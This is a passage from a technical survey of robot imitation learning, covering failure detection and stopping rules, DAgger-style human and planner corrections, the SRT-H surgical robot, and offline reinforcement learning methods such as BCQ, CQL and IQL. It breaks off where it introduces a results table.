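The copycat problem appears because the policy takes over from the expert. Other false cues cause trouble only when the scene changes. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee cup that is always next to a bowl during training. A robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

VLAs also follow misleading cues. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task of packing a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger, then the fries. The models learned to pack the fries whenever they saw one burger, without keeping track of whether they had packed the other. When the testers replaced a red apple with a red block, models acted on the color, though π0.5 resisted such substitutions to some extent.

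Codevilla and colleagues measured the effect of new surroundings by testing the same policies in the training town and in another town with different weather. The table gives success rates in percent for an older network and their improved one.

| Traffic | Older network, familiar → new | Improved network, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 79 → 24 | 97 → 90 |
| Regular | 60 → 13 | 83 → 56 |
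| Dense | 21 → 2 | 42 → 24 |

The improved network handled a change of scenery almost perfectly on empty streets, but the same change hurt its performance much more in traffic. Testing only on empty streets would have overstated its robustness. The network also reacted better to common car models and colors than to rare ones.

For VLAs, Jang and colleagues' results give a rougher comparison. Three models, π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, succeeded 93 to 96 percent of the time on Libero, a set of simulated tasks with training data from the same benchmark. On Simpler-WidowX, where the training images come from a real robot but the test is in a simulator, they succeeded only 29 to 59 percent of the time. The tasks also differ, so the change in appearance explains only part of the gap. Adding memory raised π0's success rate on Simpler-WidowX from 41.8 to 56.2 percent, but GR00T N1.5's only from 29.2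 to 31.8 percent.

A change in dynamics can be harder to detect than a change in appearance. If someone replaces a screwdriver with a heavier one of the same shape, the camera images look familiar until the arm starts to lift it. More varied training data can prepare a robot for some changes. For example, demonstrations in 32 places let a gripper work in new ones. For other changes, the robot needs a way to detect that its training no longer applies.

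### Noticing the change and stopping

A *runtime failure detector* computes a warning score while the robot works and stops the robot when the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how unusual the camera image is, or how much several separately trained policies disagree. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The detector checks many times a second, so even a very low false-alarm rate per check can interrupt many runs.

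Disagreement between policies also doesn't reveal mistakes they all share. If every policy has learned that stopped cars stay stopped, they will all agree to stay stopped when the light turns green.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, developed a method with a mathematical guarantee. They call the problem *selective imitation*: the learner has to choose both a policy and a rule for stopping. It has demonstrations with actions from the training environment, and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show states but not actions, like dashcam video without the steering commands. For policies that always act the same way in the same state, the method works as follows:

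1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the training demonstrations.
2. Pick one of them to control the robot.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of other remaining candidates, called validators. The group should disagree with the chosen policy at least as early as any other remaining candidate would, on almost every recording.
4. Run the chosen policy, and stop as soon as any validator would act differently.

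The expert's policy is one of the remaining candidates, though the learner doesn't know which. The validators will therefore usually stop the robot before it does something the expert wouldn't have done.

A small group of validators is enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry each is equally likely to disagree first. The challenger therefore disagrees before all the validators do at most once in K + 1 draws, which is at most one in ten with nine validators. A result from game theory turns this into a guarantee against every candidate, and the number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task.

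Goel and colleagues prove that the robot rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new one its cost before stopping is not much higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule. With n demonstrations and n recordings, the bounds on the chance of stopping and on the extra cost (as a share of the largest possible cost of a run) both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidates, so four times as much data roughly halves them.

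The formula's constants are large. With a million candidates and 95 percent confidence, one setting of the formula requires about 78,000 demonstrations and as many recordings to keep stops in the training environment below 5 percent. Even then, the extra cost in the new environment could be a quarter of the maximum.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Someone must already have operated safely in the new environment, so it does not cover surprises absent from the recordings. The candidates must include the expert's policy, and the states must contain the information the expert used to choose actions. Goel and colleagues also give weaker bounds for randomized policies and for experts outside the candidate set. Under any of these guarantees, the robot may still get little done, because a policy that stops immediately has no extra cost.

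They tested the idea on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, training without wind and testing with wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 demonstrations, 30 recordings, three validators and a suitable threshold, the method rarely interrupted landings in the training conditions but often did in the test conditions. This is encouraging, but they chose the validators in a simpler way that the proof does not cover.

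### When stopping is dangerous

The basic guarantee counts costs only until the robot stops, so it assumes that stopping does no harm. That is reasonable for the arm on the workbench, unless it is pressing on someone's hand. But a drone that switches off its motors falls, a walking robot that freezes mid-step may topple, and a car that stops in a fast lane can cause an accident.

Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that recognizes a blizzard and pulls over. But the car has to pull over on the same ice it wasn't trained for. It also needs room to stop. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s travels 75 m, which is more than ChauffeurNet's 64 m forward view. Bansal and colleagues excluded highway driving from its training because of this limited view.

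A second version of the guarantee scores the whole run, with the expert taking over at the alarm, so it also penalizes a policy that raises the alarm too late for the expert to recover. The expert must be ready at that moment, and the next section discusses how people take over. Without a ready expert, the machine needs a tested fallback, such as the engine-off landings that Abbeel and colleagues practiced with their helicopter.

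## Correcting the robot while it works

An expert who takes over from a struggling robot also produces training data. The next version of the policy can learn from the expert's actions how to handle a kind of state that the original demonstrations left out.

The standard method for collecting such corrections is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their recoverability bound:

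1. An expert demonstrates the task, and an algorithm trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the algorithm trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

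In step 2, the expert and the policy can share control. At each time step, the computer executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's with probability 1 − β, and β shrinks from round to round.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear rule that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps by the human driver, because most laps were very similar. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner that served as the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but later policies learned how to get free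 from the planner's labels in those states.

### Why the loss grows only linearly

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round i, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, and that policy's own run then determines the test. The loss ℓᵢ(π) is the average disagreement between a policy π and the expert in the states that πᵢ reached. *Regret* is the gap between the learner's average loss over N rounds and that of the best single policy in hindsight:

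regret = (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(π).

With a *no-regret* algorithm, this gap shrinks to zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

Each term ℓᵢ(πᵢ) measures a policy's error in states that the same policy reached. Call the second part of the formula ε_N, the average error of the best single policy on all the collected states. The average of the terms ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is then ε_N plus the regret, so at least one of the N policies has an error no larger than that in its own states. Behavior cloning gives no control over this error, which is the ε′ in the earlier bound uTε′, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the regret adds only a constant, and

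J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + constant.

With T = 100, u = 2 and an error rate of 0.001, the term uTε_N is 0.2 steps, while the quadratic term in the bound for behavior cloning is 10 steps.

As before, the growth is linear only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes, which is impossible after a crash. The error ε_N also stays high if no candidate policy can match the expert, as with the planner that had information about which drawer held the screwdriver. The theorem assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so it does not strictly cover most robot policies. Its bound on the number of rounds is pessimistic. With only a few runs per round, the bound can grow as u²T², but the kart needed only 15 rounds with laps of about 1,000 steps.

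Foster and colleagues found that interacting with the expert during training has no general advantage when the learner can represent the expert's policy. The kart result is consistent with this, since a linear rule applied to a tiny image can hardly reproduce a human's driving.

### An unfinished policy at the controls

DAgger needs an unfinished policy to drive the vehicle into the states where the policy makes mistakes. A racing game puts the kart back in the middle of the track when it falls off, but a real car has no such reset. Noise injection avoids this risk by keeping the expert in control, though the expert then corrects artificial errors that only resemble the policy's own.

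The labels can also get worse because, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger*, people need feedback from a machine to control it well. With β = 0, a human driver turns a steering wheel that has no effect. With a larger β, the wheel works only some of the time, which feels like a delay, and drivers may change their behavior in response. Pilots who overcorrect can make an aircraft oscillate, and two controllers that are each stable can become unstable if control switches between them at the wrong moments. Raising β makes training safer but moves the method back toward behavior cloning, and Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good compromise always exists. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that labeling every state also exhausts a human driver.

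### What triggers a takeover

Later methods give the expert full control for a while, and differ mainly in how they decide when.

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict when the policy would disagree with the expert. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the network learned to flag states where the policy's command would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05. The expert took over in flagged states, and only those states were added to the training data. In a racing simulator, even a policy trained by behavior cloning alone drove perfectly with this help. The expert, a rule-based controller, drove 7 percent of the time on empty tracks and 11 percent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help, while standard DAgger improved more slowly.

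But disagreement is a poor measure of danger. Taking a bend a little wide can be safe on an empty road but could be fatal beside a truck. The predictor also learns at first from states the expert visited, so, like the policy, it may be unreliable in unfamiliar ones.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, addressed unfamiliar states directly. They trained several networks on the same task and used the spread of their answers as a measure of doubt. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) summarizes the rule, the policy may act only if

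|a − ā| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max,

where a is the expert's action, ā is the average of the networks' actions, σ is their standard deviation, and Δ and σ_max are thresholds. The first condition catches wrong actions even if all the networks make the same mistake. The second catches unfamiliar states where the average happens to be right. In tests on a simulated pendulum and HalfCheetah, the method was safer and learned better than other versions of DAgger. Once the robot works without an expert, though, only the second check remains.

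Kelly and colleagues noted that *EnsembleDAgger* offered no way to choose the threshold for doubt. In their method, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the policy drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data. The system also records the networks' doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states with doubt below this threshold had 12 times fewer collisions per meter than cars that started above it, and left the road 20 times less often.

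Kelly and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger on a real car with a safety driver, though the road and obstacles existed only in software. In test drives of about a kilometer, the behavior-cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They considered this too little data for firm conclusions. Engineers today may choose between the two DAgger methods by setting, since the RLinf toolkit's documentation, *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, uses standard DAgger for simulators and HG-DAgger for a real Franka arm.

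*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses both novelty and risk as triggers, and adds a budget for human attention. For the arm on the workbench, a new tablecloth is novel but harmless, while passing a screwdriver close to someone's face is risky however often the arm has done it. An engineer can also use the budget to set a threshold. If an operator can spare 5 percent of the robot's working time, the engineer can choose the level that 5 percent of the recorded scores exceed. But a robot that needs help 10 percent of the time would then go without it for half of that time.

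### Reaction time, workload and biased corrections

HG-DAgger works only if a person notices danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people cannot react quickly enough. If noticing a problem and taking over takes one second, a car at 30 m/s travels 30 m before the person has control. The arm on the workbench, at 0.5 m/s, moves 50 cm in that time, which is more than the 30 cm at which it should stop for a hand.

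EnsembleDAgger avoids the delay because the expert issues a command at every step, but that brings back the expert's workload. Another option is to warn the expert earlier. Zhang and Cho also trained their predictor to flag disagreement one second ahead and saw similar results. But their expert was software that could take over instantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether one second is enough for a person who has been watching a screen for an hour.

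Automatic triggers let one operator supervise several robots, but requests for help can coincide. If ten robots each need help 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, two or more need it at once about 26 percent of the time. Robots must therefore be able to wait safely for help, which a drone with a low battery cannot do.

Corrections can be biased. People tend to intervene when a situation already looks bad, so the data may contain many sharp swerves and few of the small adjustments that would have made them unnecessary. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people's labels can also be inconsistent because they rely on memory. HG-DAgger collects no labels while the person lets the policy drive, so DAgger's guarantee, which assumes labels in all the states the policy visits, doesn't apply to it. Some reinforcement learning methods,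 covered in a later section, also use the timing of interventions.

A correction can be easier to give than a full command. In *Generalizable Robotic Imitation Learning*, Pérez-Dattari (2024) describes relative corrections, such as telling a slow robot to go faster without specifying a speed. This lets people teach movements they could not demonstrate. Tasks with a lot of physical contact are harder, and *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) identifies collecting informative corrections as a key challenge in these tasks.

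### Planners as teachers

A fast enough planner can label every state without fatigue, which removes most of these problems, but letting a partly trained policy drive is still dangerous.

*PLATO* (2016) reduces this danger by keeping the planner in control while moving its behavior closer to the learner's. At each step, the planner chooses the distribution of actions q that minimizes

J(q) + λ · D(q ‖ π),

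where J is the predicted cost over the next few steps, including the cost of a collision, π is the learner's policy, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that DART's analysis also uses. The machine executes an action from q. But the dataset stores the action that the planner would have chosen with λ = 0, so the learner does not train on its own mistakes.

A simplified case shows how the planner adapts. Suppose that departing from its preferred command costs c times the squared difference, and departing from the learner's command costs λ times the squared difference. The best compromise is

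(c · planner's command + λ · learner's command) / (c + λ).

With λ = 1, the learner's command gets a weight of 91 percent when the drone is in open air, where errors have minor consequences and c might be 0.1. The weight falls to 9 percent next to a wall, where c might be 10. The learner therefore influences which states the drone visits mainly where its mistakes do little harm.

This method is only as safe as the planner's model and its knowledge of the surroundings, and the planner penalizes collisions heavily but does not forbid them. The planner usually needs information that the learner won't have, so training must happen in a simulator or at a site with extra sensors. The learner never has full control during training, so it may still reach new states when it works alone.

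In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to drive a car off-road at high speed by imitating a planner, a model-predictive controller with advanced sensors. The network had only cheap on-board sensors and turned their raw data directly into steering and throttle commands. The team compared batch imitation, which trains on a fixed set of the controller's drives, with online imitation, where the network's own driving helps determine which states the controller labels. The policies trained online generalized better, and the system matched the best high-speed off-road driving of the time. This supports DAgger's central idea outside video games, but it is not evidence that collecting the labels is safe.

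The teacher can also be another learned policy. In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues study a method that first trains a policy on the exact state of the scene, then uses it to teach a camera-based policy online.

### Going back before trying again

A person who takes over from a failing robot can continue the task or first undo the robot's mistake. Hu and colleagues separate these two steps in RaC. In a *recovery* segment, the operator moves the robot back to a state from which it has succeeded before. In a *correction* segment, the operator shows how to continue from there. They tested the method on three two-armed tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeout box. It reached higher success rates with less data than either full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style interventions.

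Going back may help because the robot has less to learn. A lid can jam in many ways, and forcing it shut from each position is a separate problem. If the robot can lift the lid off, it can try again using the skills it already has.

*SurgeCount* (2026) applies a similar idea to counting surgical sponges at the end of an operation. A vision-language model checks the result of each step a two-armed robot takes. After a failed grasp, the robot returns to a recoverable state and tries again. The strongest gains came from recovering from failures rather than preventing them. Retrying doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as cutting an artery.

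### SRT-H: surgery with rehearsed mistakes

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Science Robotics*) trained a robot to perform one phase of gallbladder removal. The robot must place three clips on each of two tubes, usually the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, and then cut each tube. With the initial grasp and the movements in between, this makes 17 tasks.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which come from 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, operated a da Vinci surgical robot remotely. They used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed, so they could repeat each movement many times on the same tissue. Of about 18,300 demonstrations, 28 percent were recoveries that began from a deliberately bad instrument position, a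 far larger share than in DROID. One assistant recorded 94 percent of the demonstrations, so there was little variety between operators.

SRT-H uses two networks to learn from these recoveries. Every three seconds, a high-level policy takes recent endoscope images and outputs the next task, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs a correction, and a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me." If the flag is on, a low-level policy turns the corrective instruction into motion instead of the task. During training, the flag was on for recovery demonstrations and off for ordinary ones. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team also refined the high-level policy with DAgger, which added errors from the robot's own runs to the rehearsed ones.

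In the final test, the robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight new gallbladders. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. It finished even though its corrections were imperfect. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the correction flag was right 95 percent of the time, but the corrective instruction was right only 70 percent of the time.

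The robot's 100 percent success rate is limited evidence of reliability because it comes from only eight trials. A robot that succeeded only 69 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all eight procedures. The robot was also about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, and people reloaded the clips and changed the instruments.

The robot performed only part of an operation, despite the ZME Science headline. For the training data, people had already dissected the tissue to expose the two tubes, and the team excluded about 10 percent of the specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as a duct and an artery that crossed. The robot kept working when the team added red dye to imitate blood, but the tissue did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The trials provide evidence that the robot can do the task, with some robustness to variation between organs,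 but little evidence that it would be safe in a living patient.

### Surgical results since SRT-H

Suturing has proved harder than clipping. *SutureBot* (2025) released 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through tissue and tying a knot. Giving the policy an explicit target for the needle improved its accuracy by 59 to 74 percent. On this benchmark, the GR00T-H model in *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) completed the whole sequence in only 25 percent of attempts. On pork belly, it averaged 64 percent success across 29 subtasks, but it succeeded in only two of ten attempts at one cutting step and three of ten at the other. If the subtasks were independent and the robot could not retry, its chance of completing all 29 in a row would be at most about two in a million.

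Other work has reduced the data or equipment needed. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) used 200 demonstrations to train a robot to begin separating a gallbladder from the liver. The team left SRT, the predecessor of SRT-H, out of its comparison on this task because water or blood can damage the cameras on SRT's instruments. SRT-H's training setup also includes such cameras, a practical obstacle to using it inside a patient. In open surgery, *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) had a robot handle the thread while a surgeon sewed, and judged this feasible.

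An uncertain robot can also look at the scene again instead of asking for help. The method in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) slightly disturbs the process that generates each sequence of actions and measures how far the resulting paths diverge. If they diverge too much, the robot cuts the sequence short and plans again from a new observation. This gave the best overall success rate on a needle-handling task, though only 60 percent.

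## Learning values from a fixed dataset

Behavior cloning and DAgger teach a policy to do what an expert did or would have done. They use no information about how well those actions worked, so a failed run only gives them a bad example to copy. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can learn from failed runs too.

Suppose the dataset for the arm on the workbench contains two runs. In the first, the arm picks up the screwdriver cleanly but drops it on the way. In the second, it fumbles the grasp twice and then sets the screwdriver down perfectly. A cloned policy copies the fumbling and the drop too. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action can rank the clean grasp above the fumbled one. It can also follow the first run through the grasp and the second run after that, even though nobody demonstrated the whole sequence. Researchers call this *stitching*.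 Even the drop is useful, because it lowers the estimated value of the actions just before it.

### Values, targets and advantages

The *Q-function* of a policy π gives the expected total reward if the robot starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows π:

Q(s, a) = E[r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …].

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The arithmetic below uses γ = 0.9 for simplicity, but real robots need a discount much closer to 1. At 50 commands a second, 0.9 would shrink a reward one second away to about 0.5% of its value.

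The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π takes there. The *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If a policy chooses equally often between two grasps with Q-values of 5 and 1, the state's value is 3 and the grasps have advantages of +2 and −2.

To measure Q directly, the robot would have to run the policy, which offline learning rules out. Q-learning instead uses the fact that the total reward from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted total from the next state. Each recorded step contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and gives the *Bellman target*

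y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward y, and repeating this over the dataset carries information about a reward back one step at a time. The target doesn't depend on who chose the recorded action, so in principle Q-learning can use any off-policy data. With continuous motor commands, an algorithm can't check every a′, so it usually trains a second network, the *actor*, to output the action with the highest estimated value.

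### Extrapolation error

The maximum in the target includes actions never recorded in state s′, and a neural network outputs values for those too. Suppose the data contain one action in s′, with a value of 5, and the network estimates values of 8 and 2 for two untried actions. If rewards are zero, the target for the earlier state is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, whereas the recorded action supports only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. One step further back, the target is 6.48 instead of 4.05.

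This can happen even when the guesses are not too high on average, because taking the maximum selects the highest guess. If ten untried actions each have a true value of 3, and the network's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the highest guess averages about 6.1. With a hundred such actions, it averages about 8.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*. A robot that explores can correct it. If the arm tried the action with the guessed value of 8 and it was worth only 1, training would lower the estimate and the next target would use the recorded action. Overrated actions can be useful during exploration because they lead the robot to try new things. In offline learning, the robot never tries the action, which might be a fast swing past someone's hand, so the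 error stays.

To isolate the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard off-policy algorithm called DDPG on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

- *Final buffer*: a million steps that another DDPG learner had recorded during its own training, with a lot of random noise for variety.
- *Concurrent*: two learners trained at the same time on identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
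- *Imitation*: a million steps from an already trained expert.

The offline learner did much worse than the policy that collected the data in all three cases. The concurrent test is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and data. Only the learner choosing the actions could try an action it overrated and discover that it was bad, and that learner did better in every trial. On the expert data, the offline learner soon preferred actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

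The problem occurred even with a large and varied dataset, and it also occurs when there are only a few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that in Atari games, where the player chooses among a few buttons, existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

### Staying near the recorded actions

The first remedy is to consider only actions similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a generative network to propose n actions that the data make plausible in the current state. A second network may adjust each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value:

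π(s) = the adjusted proposal aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the largest Q, where |ξ| ≤ Φ.

BCQ is close to behavior cloning when it makes one proposal (n = 1) and no adjustment (Φ = 0), and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. In the example above, it would propose an action near the recorded one and assign the earlier state a value of about 4.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method, for environments with a finite list of states and no randomness, finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as whoever collected the data. In simulation, the full method learned from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and clearly outperformed it. When the expert data had no added randomness, however, plain behavior cloning did best.

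Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got similar results with a much simpler change to an existing algorithm called TD3. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximize

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. The second term is the squared error that behavior cloning uses. Suppose the recorded command is 0.3 and the estimated value rises by 2 for each unit of increase in the command. The best compromise is then λ above the recorded command, so λ = 0.1 gives a command of 0.4. If the rise in value is an extrapolation error, the policy still moves in the wrong direction, but only by 0.1.

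TD3+BC matched the best methods of the time in less than half the computing time. It became a standard baseline, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which improved it by adding design choices introduced after it. The weakness of TD3+BC is that its penalty pulls the policy toward every recorded action, including the bad ones.

### Lowering the values of untried actions

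Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the value estimates instead of restricting the policy. One version minimizes the average over the dataset of

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − y)²,

where the sum runs over all possible actions a′, a is the recorded action and y is the Bellman target. The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first acts as a penalty when other actions look better than the recorded one.

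If three actions have values of 8, 5 and 2, and the recorded action is the one with value 5, the logarithm is 8.05 and the bracket is 3.05. In each training step, the logarithm pushes all three values down in proportion to exp Q, so 95 percent of that push falls on the 8. The bracket's last term pushes the recorded action's value up, and the Bellman term keeps it from rising too far. Training lowers the untried action's value until the action no longer looks attractive, unless other data support the high value.

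If α is large enough, the learned values, averaged over the policy's actions, don't overestimate how well the policy will do from any recorded state. The value of an individual action can still be too high. CQL also doesn't prevent the policy from reaching unfamiliar states once it controls the robot, so the policy's errors can compound like those of a cloned policy.

Too much pessimism also hurts performance. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking robots, and CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

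### Learning only from recorded actions

The third approach never asks the network about an untried action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimates the value of the best recorded action in a state with an asymmetric average called an *expectile*. It trains V to minimize

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

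where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally and V is the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so V moves toward the top of the range. If the data contain two actions equally often, worth 5 and 1, V is 3 at τ = 0.5, 4.6 at τ = 0.9 and 4.96 at τ = 0.99. It can never reach the guessed 8, because that value never enters the calculation.

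IQL then trains Q toward the target r + γ·V(s′). Keeping V separate from Q prevents the algorithm from overvaluing an action that succeeded by luck. Suppose the arm tosses the screwdriver toward the bench and it happens to land in the right place. An upper expectile over outcomes would rate the toss as an excellent action. IQL first averages over the outcomes of each action, then takes the expectile only over actions, so with enough recorded tosses, the misses lower the toss's estimated value.

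The result is a set of values, and IQL still needs a policy. It uses *advantage-weighted regression*, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived from a simple question: which policy has the highest expected advantage if it may differ only by a limited amount from μ, the policy that collected the data? With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of difference, the answer is

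π(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and a smaller β allows larger departures from the data. Training such a policy is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, except that each recorded action has a weight of exp(A/β).

The two grasps with advantages of +2 and −2 get weights of 7.4 and 0.14 at β = 1, so the new policy chooses the better one 98 percent of the time. At β = 4, it does so 73 percent of the time, and at very large β it copies the data. Small values of β are risky because one example with an overestimated advantage could dominate training. At β = 1, an advantage of 10 already gives a weight of 22,000. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weights.

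Advantage-weighted regression can be used alone, with each action's advantage based on the rewards that followed it in its own run. A grasp's estimated advantage then depends on what the original operator did next, even if another run contains a better continuation. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods limited to one round of improvement did very poorly on tasks that require stitching, or combining parts of different runs, such as crossing a maze that no recorded run crosses efficiently. IQL did much better because it repeatedly updates its value targets, which carries value estimates from one run to another.

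### How much the data must cover

All these methods depend on *coverage*, meaning which states and actions the dataset contains. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with a number C*, the largest value of

(how often the best policy takes action a in state s) / (how often the pair appears in the data).

If the best policy collected the data, C* is 1. If a grasp makes up 2 percent of the best policy's actions but 0.5 percent of the data, C* is at least 4. If the grasp is missing from the data, C* is infinite and there is no guarantee.

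Earlier theory usually required the data to cover every policy, including very bad ones, which for a helicopter would mean recording crashes. With C*, the data need only include what a good policy would do, which a competent pilot can supply. Bad runs can still help but aren't necessary.

To benefit from this weaker condition, an algorithm has to distrust values that rest on little evidence. In the simplest case, with a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues choose the action with the largest

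(average recorded reward) − √(log(2|A|/δ) / 2N(a)),

where |A| is the number of actions, N(a) is how often action a appears and δ is a small probability of error.

For example, suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of nine others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The data contain the first action 400 times and each of the others once. With 92 percent probability, at least one of the nine gave 1 in the data, and an algorithm that compares averages will then choose such an action. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.73 for an action seen once and 0.09 for one seen 400 times. Subtracting it leaves the first action with a score of 0.41 and the others with at most −0.73, so the first action is chosen.

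Rashidinejad and colleagues extended this to multi-step tasks with finitely many states. If the data come almost entirely from the best policy, the performance gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. With more mixed data, it shrinks as 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data reduces the gap tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The same algorithm achieves both rates, and users don't have to specify how mixed the data are. For a single decision, though, copying the most common action works far better than pessimism if the best action makes up more than half of the data.

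### When it beats behavior cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two directly. They assumed that the total reward of a run is at most 1, as when it counts only as a success or failure. Ignoring logarithms and constants, their bounds on the gap to the best policy are

- behavior cloning: (C* − 1)·H/2 + |S|·H/N
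- pessimistic offline learning: √(C*·|S|·H/N) + C*·|S|·H/N,

where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon and |S| is the number of states. The first term for cloning doesn't shrink with more data, because a policy that copies a flawed demonstrator perfectly keeps the flaws. If the demonstrator is perfect, C* is 1 and this term disappears. As in Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis, no offline method can then do better than cloning in the worst case.

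With nearly perfect demonstrations, whether offline learning can match or beat cloning depends on how many states are *critical*, meaning that only a few actions work there. In a wide room, a robot can head for the door in many ways, and it can learn from the recorded rewards that most of them work. The doorway is critical because only a few actions avoid the frame. Kumar and colleagues proved that offline learning can do at least as well as cloning if only about one step per horizon is critical, because it quickly learns which actions are good enough in the other states. The proof covers one particular algorithm and requires the data to contain every action in every state several times, which expert recordings never do.

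At the other extreme is a walk along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Every state there is critical, so this advantage disappears. Offline learning is therefore most useful where mistakes are easy to correct, but many dangerous tasks are more like the cliff walk than the room.

Kumar and colleagues found a much larger advantage with noisy data, which, like DART's demonstrations, include recoveries from mistakes. The noisy dataset was as large as the expert one and included failed attempts. The table gives results from three simulated tasks, in percent.

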